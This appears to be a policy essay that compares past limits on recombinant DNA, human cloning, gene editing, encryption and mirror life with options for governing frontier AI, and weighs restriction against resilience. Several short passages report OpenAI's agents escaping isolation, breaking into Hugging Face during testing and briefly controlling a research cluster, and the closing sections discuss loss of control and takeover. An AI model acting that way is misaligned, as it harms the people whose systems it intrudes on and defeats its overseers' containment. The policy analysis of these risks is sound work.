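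Scientists had several reasons to comply with the pause. The leaders in the field who asked for it were giving up their own experiments, and rival researchers were stopping too. The pause was short and covered a small part of biology. Lawyers at Asilomar also warned that researchers could be sued if someone got hurt, and many researchers expected politicians to impose stricter rules if scientists did nothing. Some still resented the precautions. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who said at an earlier meeting that "it behooves us to accept some risk" and complained that precautions would mean fewer grants and slower cancer research.

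In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the Asilomar principles into guidelines. According to *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops*, the guidelines were binding on research the NIH funded and also influenced private companies. A university scientist who broke them could lose the grants the laboratory depended on. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without the necessary approval, and the NIH withdrew some of his grants.

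The NIH still depended on scientists to be honest about what they did. In 1977 a team in San Francisco copied the rat insulin gene using a ring of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The public found out months later from a journalist.

Berg and colleagues had expected the rules to loosen as scientists learned more, and the NIH began relaxing them in December 1978. Tests suggested that the standard laboratory bacteria were very unlikely to cause an epidemic, and nobody had traced an illness to the new methods. Scientists, who were hardly neutral, also lobbied for the change. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes coordinated efforts by the NIH and a European organisation of molecular biologists to relax the American guidelines. The new version suggested that anyone who wanted special precautions should have to justify them.

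Governments would find it harder to repeat this approach with AI. Frontier developers mostly spend private money, so officials can't threaten to withdraw grants. Biologists could also test whether weakened bacteria survived outside the laboratory before relying on them. OpenAI also tried to isolate its agents, but they still broke into Hugging Face.

### Why the United Nations could not ban human cloning

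In 1996 Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult's cell. They took the nucleus, which holds most of a cell's DNA, from a ewe's udder cell and put it into an egg whose own nucleus they had removed. They made 277 such eggs, and one developed into a lamb.

Many governments responded by banning the same procedure in people. In 2001 Britain made placing a cloned embryo in a woman a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. The US House of Representatives voted for a ban that year and again in 2003, but the Senate never passed one. Several states have bans, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claims the power to stop an attempt, but no federal law makes cloning a baby a crime.

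Congress and the United Nations (UN) both got stuck on whether a ban on cloning babies should also cover cloning embryos for research. Almost every government opposed cloning babies, and in 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty against it. The United States and its allies on the issue insisted that the treaty also forbid cloning embryos for research, which Britain and China, among others, wanted to allow. In March 2005 the General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. It called on governments to prohibit all human cloning "inasmuch as" it was incompatible with human dignity, which left each government to decide what that meant.

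Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence could make the same mistake. Many governments might agree not to build a machine that nobody can control, but far fewer would agree to stop research that could lead to one, because much of that research has other uses. However, a law that covered only the finished system might let a developer get very close to superintelligence without breaking it, much as a laboratory that has made a cloned embryo needs only one more step to start a pregnancy.

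### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

Doctors can edit some of a patient's cells without affecting the patient's future children. Heritable editing changes an embryo, so the person who grows from it can pass the change on. CRISPR, a method that cuts DNA at a chosen place, has made this much easier since 2012. But the cut can cause large, unintended changes in an embryo, and sometimes the loss of a whole chromosome (Hunt, 2026, *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*). Hunt reports that 70 countries prohibit heritable editing by law.

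In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited, changing a gene called CCR5 to try to make them resistant to HIV. A court in Shenzhen found that he had forged ethics documents and recruited couples affected by HIV without establishing that the procedure was safe or effective, according to China Daily's *He Jiankui gets 3 years for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019). The court also found that he was seeking profit, and it sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000). Two colleagues received shorter sentences, one of them suspended. The authorities also banned He Jiankui from reproductive medicine for life, according to MIT Technology Review's *He Jiankui sentenced to three years in prison for CRISPR babies*. He was out of prison by April 2022.

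China had rules against implanting edited embryos, but breaking them was not a specific crime, so prosecutors had to charge He Jiankui with practising medicine illegally. China made it a crime in 2021, with a maximum sentence of seven years.

The Chinese authorities didn't discover the experiment in time to prevent it. Several American scientists had heard about He Jiankui's plans, and some objected privately, but none raised a public alarm. A journalist found the project in a public register of medical trials, where his team had entered it after the twins were born. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientist Behind First CRISPR-Modified Babies Sentenced to Three Years in Prison* reports that the public learned a third edited baby had been born only when the court confirmed it. Edited embryos and babies look like any others, so the experiment might never have been discovered if He Jiankui had wanted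 secrecy more than fame.

### Law, stigma, difficulty or lack of demand

Bans can't fully explain why nobody has cloned a person, since most American states have never made it a crime. Technical difficulty is a bigger reason. Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned two monkeys, but it took 79 embryos and 21 surrogate mothers. A similar attempt with people would probably cause many miscarriages and might produce very sick children. Yet companies sell cloned dogs for about $50,000, so an unscrupulous team could at least try.

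Few people would pay scientists to clone a baby or edit an embryo's genes. Ordinary fertility treatment already helps many couples who can't conceive, and most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Only the few couples whose embryos would all be affected would need editing. Most scientists would also expect to lose their jobs and their colleagues' respect if they tried either procedure. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness, but Russia's health ministry called it premature, and he has not announced a pregnancy.

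Some of these barriers to heritable editing are now weakening. Base editing, a newer method, can change a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands. Hunt describes two studies that used it to edit early human embryos much more precisely than before, though scientists say serious obstacles remain. Amander Clark, a biologist in Los Angeles who was not involved, said she had considered embryo editing "a non-starter" six years earlier.

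Investors have become interested too. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes a June 2025 meeting in Berkeley where scientists and entrepreneurs discussed editing embryos to make people smarter and stronger as well as healthier. Three American start-ups, Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, were considering embryo editing that year. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics. Origin Genomics tests editing tools in New York on cells from donated embryos, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026).

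American law allows privately funded laboratory research on editing embryos. But since 2015, Congress's yearly spending bills have barred the FDA from considering any application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. A company that wanted to do so would have to get that policy changed or go abroad. It would also face opposition from other biotechnology companies. In May 2025, an industry group and two scientific societies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing. A scandal over edited babies could hurt their members, who treat existing patients.

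The past few decades are therefore weak evidence of whether a ban would survive strong demand. If a safe gene edit could make children healthier or cleverer, governments would face much more pressure to allow it, and rich parents could travel to a country that did.

### How encryption escaped American control

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s, governments and armies controlled most of the best methods. In 1976 two American researchers, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, published a way for strangers to communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) describes how the US government tried to slow the spread of such methods so its intelligence agencies could keep reading foreign messages. The paper comes from a think tank that supports strong encryption,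 but it documents the policy in detail.

The US government classed encryption products as munitions, like missiles. In the early 1990s it usually refused to let companies export software with keys longer than 40 bits, so companies such as Microsoft had to sell weaker versions of their products abroad. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1997 a student at Berkeley used about 250 networked computers to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. At the same speed, finding a 128-bit key would take more than 10²³ years.

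In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption. It was uploaded only to American sites, but copies soon reached users overseas. The Justice Department investigated him for three years and brought no charges. In 1994 an engineer named Phil Karn learned that the export rules allowed him to send a book of encryption code abroad, but not a floppy disk containing the same code. PGP's supporters later exported a version as printed books, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into working software.

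The government also tried to make strong encryption acceptable to the police. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper Chip, which would have encrypted phone calls while the government kept a copy of every key. Companies and privacy groups objected, and in 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a flaw that undermined the chip.

President Clinton moved most commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996, and his administration then raised the limits on key length. In September 1999 it announced that it would remove nearly all restrictions on retail products, and the new rules followed in January 2000. By then more than 500 foreign companies in nearly 70 countries made or sold encryption products. One study, cited by Kehl and colleagues, predicted that the controls would cost the American economy $35 billion to $95 billion over five years. It also found that the controls had no discernible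 effect on national security. Outsiders can't judge that claim, because any messages the agencies read would be secret. The controls probably did delay strong encryption in ordinary products for several years.

### Would controls on model weights fail too?

Encryption controls failed partly because copying software costs almost nothing. The same is true of published AI model weights, but not of weights a company keeps on its own servers.

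A good programmer could also write a strong encryption program from published research, so American companies had foreign competitors almost everywhere. Far fewer companies can build a frontier model, but some of them are Chinese, and an American ban on publishing weights would not apply to them.

Export controls on encryption cost software companies sales because banks and online shops needed strong encryption on their customers' computers. An AI company can sell access to a hosted model without handing over the weights, so controls on weights would do less damage to its business.

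The weak encryption made for export also endangered Americans. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick some browsers and websites into using the old export-grade keys, which had remained in the software long after the rules changed. Limits on AI hacking tools could similarly leave defenders exposed unless vetted ones were exempt.

Courts gave encryption's supporters another argument. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 because the government required a licence before he could publish an encryption program he had written. Two of the three appeal judges ruled for him in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). They held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, can be speech protected by the First Amendment. They objected that officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds and delay a decision indefinitely, and that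 applicants couldn't challenge a refusal in court.

This ruling is weaker support for publishing weights than people sometimes suggest. The court withdrew it on 30 September 1999 so that a larger panel could hear the case, according to the order in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999). The government loosened its rules before the rehearing. A judge dismissed the rest of the case in 2003 because Bernstein lacked standing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Another appeal court, the Sixth Circuit, did rule in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger. Junger later settled, partly to avoid risking that victory, as he explains in LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein cryptography case is dismissed*.

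Weights also differ from source code, which programmers read to understand one another's ideas. The judges in Bernstein's case relied on that use of source code, and they left open whether the same protection covers object code, the version a computer runs. Scientists study weights, but nobody can read billions of them the way programmers read source code. If weights count as speech, a licensing law would have a better chance in court with clear criteria, a short deadline for decisions and a right of appeal, which the rules Bernstein challenged lacked.

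### Stopping mirror life before anyone makes it

Many molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things mostly use one form of each. For example, they build proteins from left-handed amino acids. Mirror life would be an organism built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, Glickstein (2026) expects that scientists might be able to in 10 to 30 years.

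In December 2024 the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in the journal Science that nobody should create mirror bacteria without convincing evidence that they would be safe. They were concerned that immune systems, which recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, might miss bacteria made of mirror-image molecules. The viruses that normally kill bacteria probably couldn't infect them. Mirror bacteria would have less usable food, but they might still spread through people, animals and plants. Several of the scientists had hoped to build mirror organisms but changed their minds after studying the risks, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

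Other scientists are less certain. British government advisers noted that a mirror bacterium's unusual structure might also make it harder for it to infect normal cells, according to the Russian-language site KZ24 News. Scientists would have to create the feared bacterium to settle the question by experiment.

Since the warning, scientists have held conferences in Paris, Manchester and Singapore, but deciding which research to stop is hard. Individual mirror molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror ribosome, the machine in a cell that builds proteins, could produce those drugs much more easily, but it would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* says there is no established way to identify which research to restrict. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) finds broad agreement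 that nobody should create mirror life, but says preventing it is proving difficult.

A strategy RAND published in July 2026, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, calls for action before the first mirror organism exists, because containing it afterwards might be impossible. The United States would start by working with other scientific powers, especially China, and would share its research openly, because secrecy could make rivals suspect a weapons programme.

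People who want to ban superintelligence also argue for acting before it is too late, and they too struggle to decide which earlier steps to forbid. But most of the scientists best placed to build mirror life seem willing not to build it, and no large company is counting on it for revenue, whereas the leading AI companies are competing to build more capable systems. It is too early to call the mirror-life campaign a success, since nobody could have built a mirror organism in the two years since the warning.

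### Where frontier AI fits

The table gives rough judgements rather than measurements.

| Technology | Commercial value | Who could do it | Would outsiders notice? | How easy is it to copy? | Outcome of the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Unclear, later very large | A small number of laboratories | Often only if scientists reported it | Easy for trained biologists | Pause held; rules later relaxed |
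| Human cloning | Small | A few skilled teams | Perhaps not | Hard | No confirmed case |
| Heritable gene editing | Small, perhaps growing | Many laboratories, though not safely | Probably not | Fairly easy to attempt | Three known babies |
| Strong encryption in the 1990s | Large | Good programmers anywhere | Rarely | Very easy | Government gave up most controls |
| Mirror life | Small, though mirror molecules may be valuable | Nobody yet | Perhaps, from years of published research | A living cell would copy itself | Too early to judge |
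| Training a frontier model | Very large | A few companies | Yes for the largest runs, less so for research inside a company | Hard, but cheaper each year | No agreed limit on training |
| Running published weights | Very large | Anyone with enough chips | Rarely | Very easy | Nobody can recall the copies |

Frontier model training is easier to monitor than most of the other cases, because few companies can do it and outsiders can detect the largest runs. The main obstacle to stopping it is its commercial value, since none of these examples shows a government permanently stopping something that so many customers wanted. Recombinant DNA also became very valuable, but by then the rules let companies use it, which makes it a better precedent for safety conditions on AI development than for a ban.

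We should be careful about drawing lessons from so few cases, especially because people remember them for being dramatic. A technology that developers quietly abandoned after a regulator raised concerns would probably not be among them, so successful restraint may be more common than these cases suggest. They may also leave out failures that nobody detected. If He Jiankui had kept quiet, we might think nobody had ever broken the ban on gene-edited babies.

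## Is it better to restrict AI or to protect society from its misuse?

If governments can't keep a technology from spreading, they can still prepare for the harm it might do. Some researchers think governments should put most of their effort into that and much less into controlling who has AI. This approach works best where defenders can act quickly and recover from mistakes. That is often the case with hacking, much less so with a deadly engineered virus, and perhaps not at all with an AI system that nobody can control.

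### The case against relying on restriction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because companies take a long time to turn a new ability into products and reorganise their work around them. They oppose "nonproliferation" policies, which limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences or a ban on open-weight models.

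They argue that such limits are hard to enforce because many people already know how to build capable models and training keeps getting cheaper. Limits also concentrate power in a few companies, and only their staff would be able to study the best models closely. If thousands of products then depended on one model, a single flaw could expose them all, much as worms in the 2000s spread through computers running Microsoft Windows. A society that relied on keeping capable models scarce would be unprepared if somebody leaked a model's weights or found a cheaper way to train one.

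Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, a system's capacity to deal with harm. It includes making harm less likely after a shock, such as a leak of a model's weights, and limiting the damage if harm occurs anyway. They give the example of phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into revealing passwords. Email services filter suspicious messages, browsers warn about fake websites and employers train their staff, but nobody tries to stop criminals from writing emails. The filters, warnings and training can work whether a person or an AI wrote the message.

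*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the Knight First Amendment Institute's 2026 reply to the writer Derek Thompson, says that interventions need special justification if they restrict people before any harm has occurred, burden someone other than the wrongdoer, or bypass the normal process of government. The June order against Fable 5 arguably did all three.

They don't reject every restriction. They call export controls on chips a modest measure, and accept that limiting access to advanced models might help in the short run. But they think restriction can provide only a few months, which governments should use to strengthen defences. They admit that governments have done little of this so far. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, while a president can restrict a company with one order. That helps explain why restriction is tempting,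 but it's also a weakness in their proposal.

### Avoid, defend, remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts defences by when they take effect. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write a convincing email to someone at an arms manufacturer. The company can help avoid the attack by making employees' contact details hard to find. It can defend itself by requiring a colleague's approval before anyone opens sensitive files. It can limit the damage from a theft by keeping false documents among the real ones, so the thief doesn't know which to trust.

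The table gives some of their examples for hacking and loss of control, and applies the same approach to disease.

| Stage | Cyberattack on infrastructure | Engineered disease | Gradual loss of control to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Cooperate across borders to catch attackers | Screen orders for DNA | Limit automation of high-stakes decisions |
| Defend | Use AI to find and fix flaws | Improve ventilation, stockpile masks | Require human approval and audits |
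| Remedy | Keep backup systems, plan repairs | Treat patients, produce vaccines | Remove harmful AI systems from power |

Bernardi and colleagues want these measures in addition to restrictions on AI. For example, they recommend that developers release new models in stages to give everyone else time to adapt. They also warn that adaptation can be slow. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers became widely understood.

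### Bostrom's black ball

Adaptation requires a workable defence. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, considers what would happen without one. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

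To show what a black ball might look like, Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Somebody would use it, because a few people would destroy a city even if they died doing it. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million is like this, or over 8,000 people worldwide. Punishment wouldn't deter them. Even halving their number might reduce the danger from this kind of technology by only 5 or 10%, because those who remained could still do enormous damage.

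Other measures would also fail, because scientists elsewhere would rediscover the secret and nobody could collect all the world's glass and batteries. Stopping all research would itself be a catastrophe. The remaining option is to catch each attacker while they are preparing, which would require the authorities to watch everyone. Some form of global government would have to make every country take part, since one unwatched country could be enough for a disaster.

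Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings as they arrive and alerts officers to suspicious activity. If this cost about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1% of global economic output.

He doesn't recommend building such a system, and he warns that it could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority control everyone else's lives. He claims only that the possibility of a black ball is one reason for stronger surveillance and global government, without judging whether it outweighs the reasons against them. But he worries that governments would be too slow if they waited until the danger was obvious.

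*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* acknowledges that this claim is limited but still rejects it, partly because a government with total surveillance might itself cause a catastrophe, and nobody would be able to resist. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković adds that repression could radicalise some of the people it was meant to control. His main example is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, so the warning is plausible but the evidence for it isn't strong. He would start by mapping possible technologies to find the dangerous ones early.

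A downloadable model that let anyone make a pandemic virus at home would nearly be a black ball. Hong and colleagues' trial suggests that mid-2025 models were far from giving beginners that ability. As long as attackers need something scarce, governments can control access to it instead of watching everybody. Bostrom himself suggests letting a few closely monitored companies make DNA, so that people don't own DNA synthesis machines.

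### Hacking

When a software company publishes a fix, attackers can study what changed, find the flaw and attack anyone who hasn't installed the fix. AI makes this faster. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World’s Cyber Defense Window* describes an attack on users of PaperCut, a program that manages printers. The attacker began building and testing the attack four days after a security warning in August 2026, and broke into the first real victim less than four hours later. The campaign reached 395 organisations in 48 countries, though the attacker gained administrator control of the wider network at only 12.

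Many defenders take weeks to fix vulnerabilities. The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities* cites a 2026 Verizon report that found the median time to finish installing fixes had risen from 32 days to 43. According to Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026), the security company Synack found the opposite trend among its customers, whose average repair time fell from 63 days in 2024 to 38 in 2025. Both findings could be right, because organisations that pay for security testing are probably more careful than most.

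A software maker usually pays to write a fix, but each customer pays to test and install it. ITPro's *Why patching velocity matters as Claude Mythos supercharges vulnerability discovery* quotes a security manager who says that customers don't install fixes faster just because software makers release them faster. In *Anthropic Mythos*, Blank (2026) expects many smaller users to remain unprotected for years. Weak points can also be easy to overlook. Eurasia Review reports attacks on internet-connected refrigeration controllers at about 700 French supermarkets.

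*The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Help Net Security, 2026) cites Google figures showing that attackers exploited 141 flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly rate rose by about two-thirds, and Google thinks AI may be part of the reason. But attackers exploited only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026, so defenders can prevent many attacks by first fixing the flaws attackers are most likely to exploit.

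Some of the more frightening statistics need careful interpretation. The Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks attacks, puts the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation at one day in 2026 and predicts one minute in 2027, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era*. That average includes only the few flaws that attackers exploit and leaves out the thousands they ignore. Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing* (2026) also cautions that the site's data may be less relevant than it appears.

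Fixes won't stop every attack, however quickly people install them. When AI agents attacked the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure in September, the attack took 19 minutes to detect, but the response didn't begin for another 19 hours. Dick O'Brien of the security company Symantec therefore tells organisations to limit what an intruder can reach, Infosecurity Magazine reports.

The evidence suggests that AI has helped attackers most against organisations that are slow to respond. Governments could reduce this advantage by paying for better security at places such as small hospitals and water companies. Resilience is also a good response to hacking because most victims can restore their systems from backups.

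### Engineered disease

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to stop biological attacks while they are still being prepared, for example through DNA screening. Once a contagious virus is spreading, defenders have a much harder job. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain approved a fully tested vaccine that December. That was extraordinarily fast for a vaccine, but more than a million people had already died.

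A software company can copy a fix to millions of computers in hours, but every dose of a vaccine has to be made and injected. At the end of 2021, only about one in ten people in low-income countries had received a COVID-19 vaccine.

Governments have to pay for much of the preparation, since companies can't make money from a vaccine against a virus that doesn't exist yet. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, explains that markets supply too little safety because it is often a public good, which benefits people whether or not they pay. As one remedy, he considers taxing AI companies for the danger they create. Better ventilation and testing sewage for viruses would be good uses of the money because they would also help against natural outbreaks.

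Researchers can't measure the balance between attack and defence in biology by counting incidents, as Google does for hacking. Hong and colleagues' trial used older models and didn't test defences. The balance is therefore much less certain than for hacking, and a mistake could kill far more people. Both points make it easier to justify restricting AI models' information on dangerous viruses than their information on software.

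### When the government is the danger

Restricting AI gives power to governments, which can also misuse it. Laws often exempt governments' most dangerous uses of AI. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It generally bans the police from using live facial recognition in public, but makes exceptions, such as to find a missing person or prevent a terrorist attack.

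Mass surveillance used to require a large staff. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees in 1989. AI could monitor messages and cameras with far fewer people, leaving fewer who might refuse an order or talk to a journalist.

A licensing system would also let officials favour companies that supported the government or punish one whose chatbot criticised it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk as a worrying example of official control over AI. They also fear that each new technology would bring demands for more permanent powers. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of Senator Dianne Feinstein's bill would have made it a crime to share any bomb-making instructions online. The version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime, which shows that legislators can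 also correct an overreaction.

A state monopoly on the best AI models would be harder to correct because independent researchers couldn't check the government's claims about them, and its opponents would have no comparable tools.

Large companies can also benefit from restrictions on AI. Regulators rely on them for technical information and may end up writing rules that favour them and shut out their competitors, a problem known as regulatory capture. But spending on resilience also attracts companies that profit from it, such as Synack and Symantec, which both make money when organisations worry about hacking.

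Delaying a model can also do harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new model would help doctors save 10,000 lives a year, and a safety review holds it back for six months. The delay would lead to 5,000 deaths, but it would still save lives overall if it reduced the chance of a disaster that killed 10 million people by more than 0.05 percentage points. Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing policy on such calculations because nobody can reliably estimate the probabilities. But the same uncertainty makes it hard to show that the delay would do more harm than good.

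### What supporters of restriction can reply

Supporters of restriction can answer that holding back dangerous models gives defenders the time they need. Project Glasswing was an attempt to do this. Even if a government can't stop older AI abilities from spreading, it can still supervise the few companies building the most advanced models.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that criminals don't have to wait for businesses' slow adoption of AI, so their argument about misuse depends on defenders keeping up. In 2025 they wrote that better automated searches for software flaws tend to favour defenders. The evidence from 2026 doesn't yet support that claim for organisations that take weeks to install a fix.

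Their argument also allows for many laws. According to a review in the online legal journal Jotwell, it doesn't extend to rules on existing harms, such as deepfakes. And people can agree with their conclusions without thinking that AI is normal. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* rejects the comparison with earlier inventions but argues that AI's differences make it even more important not to slow down defensive AI while adversaries improve their attacks.

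### Why resilience helps less against loss of control

Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic loss of control speculative, and argue that the defences people need against criminals would also help against a misbehaving AI system. This is partly true, since Hugging Face detected the break-in by OpenAI's agents without knowing who was responsible. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies to test an AI system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, which would expose many faults early. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while they were still being tested.

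Defenders against misuse can often use AI at least as good as the attacker's. But if the attacker were itself the most capable AI system in the world, defenders would have to rely on weaker models or on copies of the attacker. It might also control the computers they needed to respond, as OpenAI's agents briefly controlled one of the company's research clusters.

Bernardi and colleagues discuss a slower loss of control, in which businesses and governments hand over more and more decisions to AI until people can no longer oversee them. Audits and human approval could help a great deal during this process. The remedy Bernardi and colleagues suggest is to remove a harmful system from power, but this works only if people still have enough power to do it.

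Some forms of resilience could increase the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor support open models and competition between developers, but concede that both might make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing these policies cautiously and being ready to change course. A government could stop encouraging open models if the danger grew, but it couldn't recall copies people had already downloaded.
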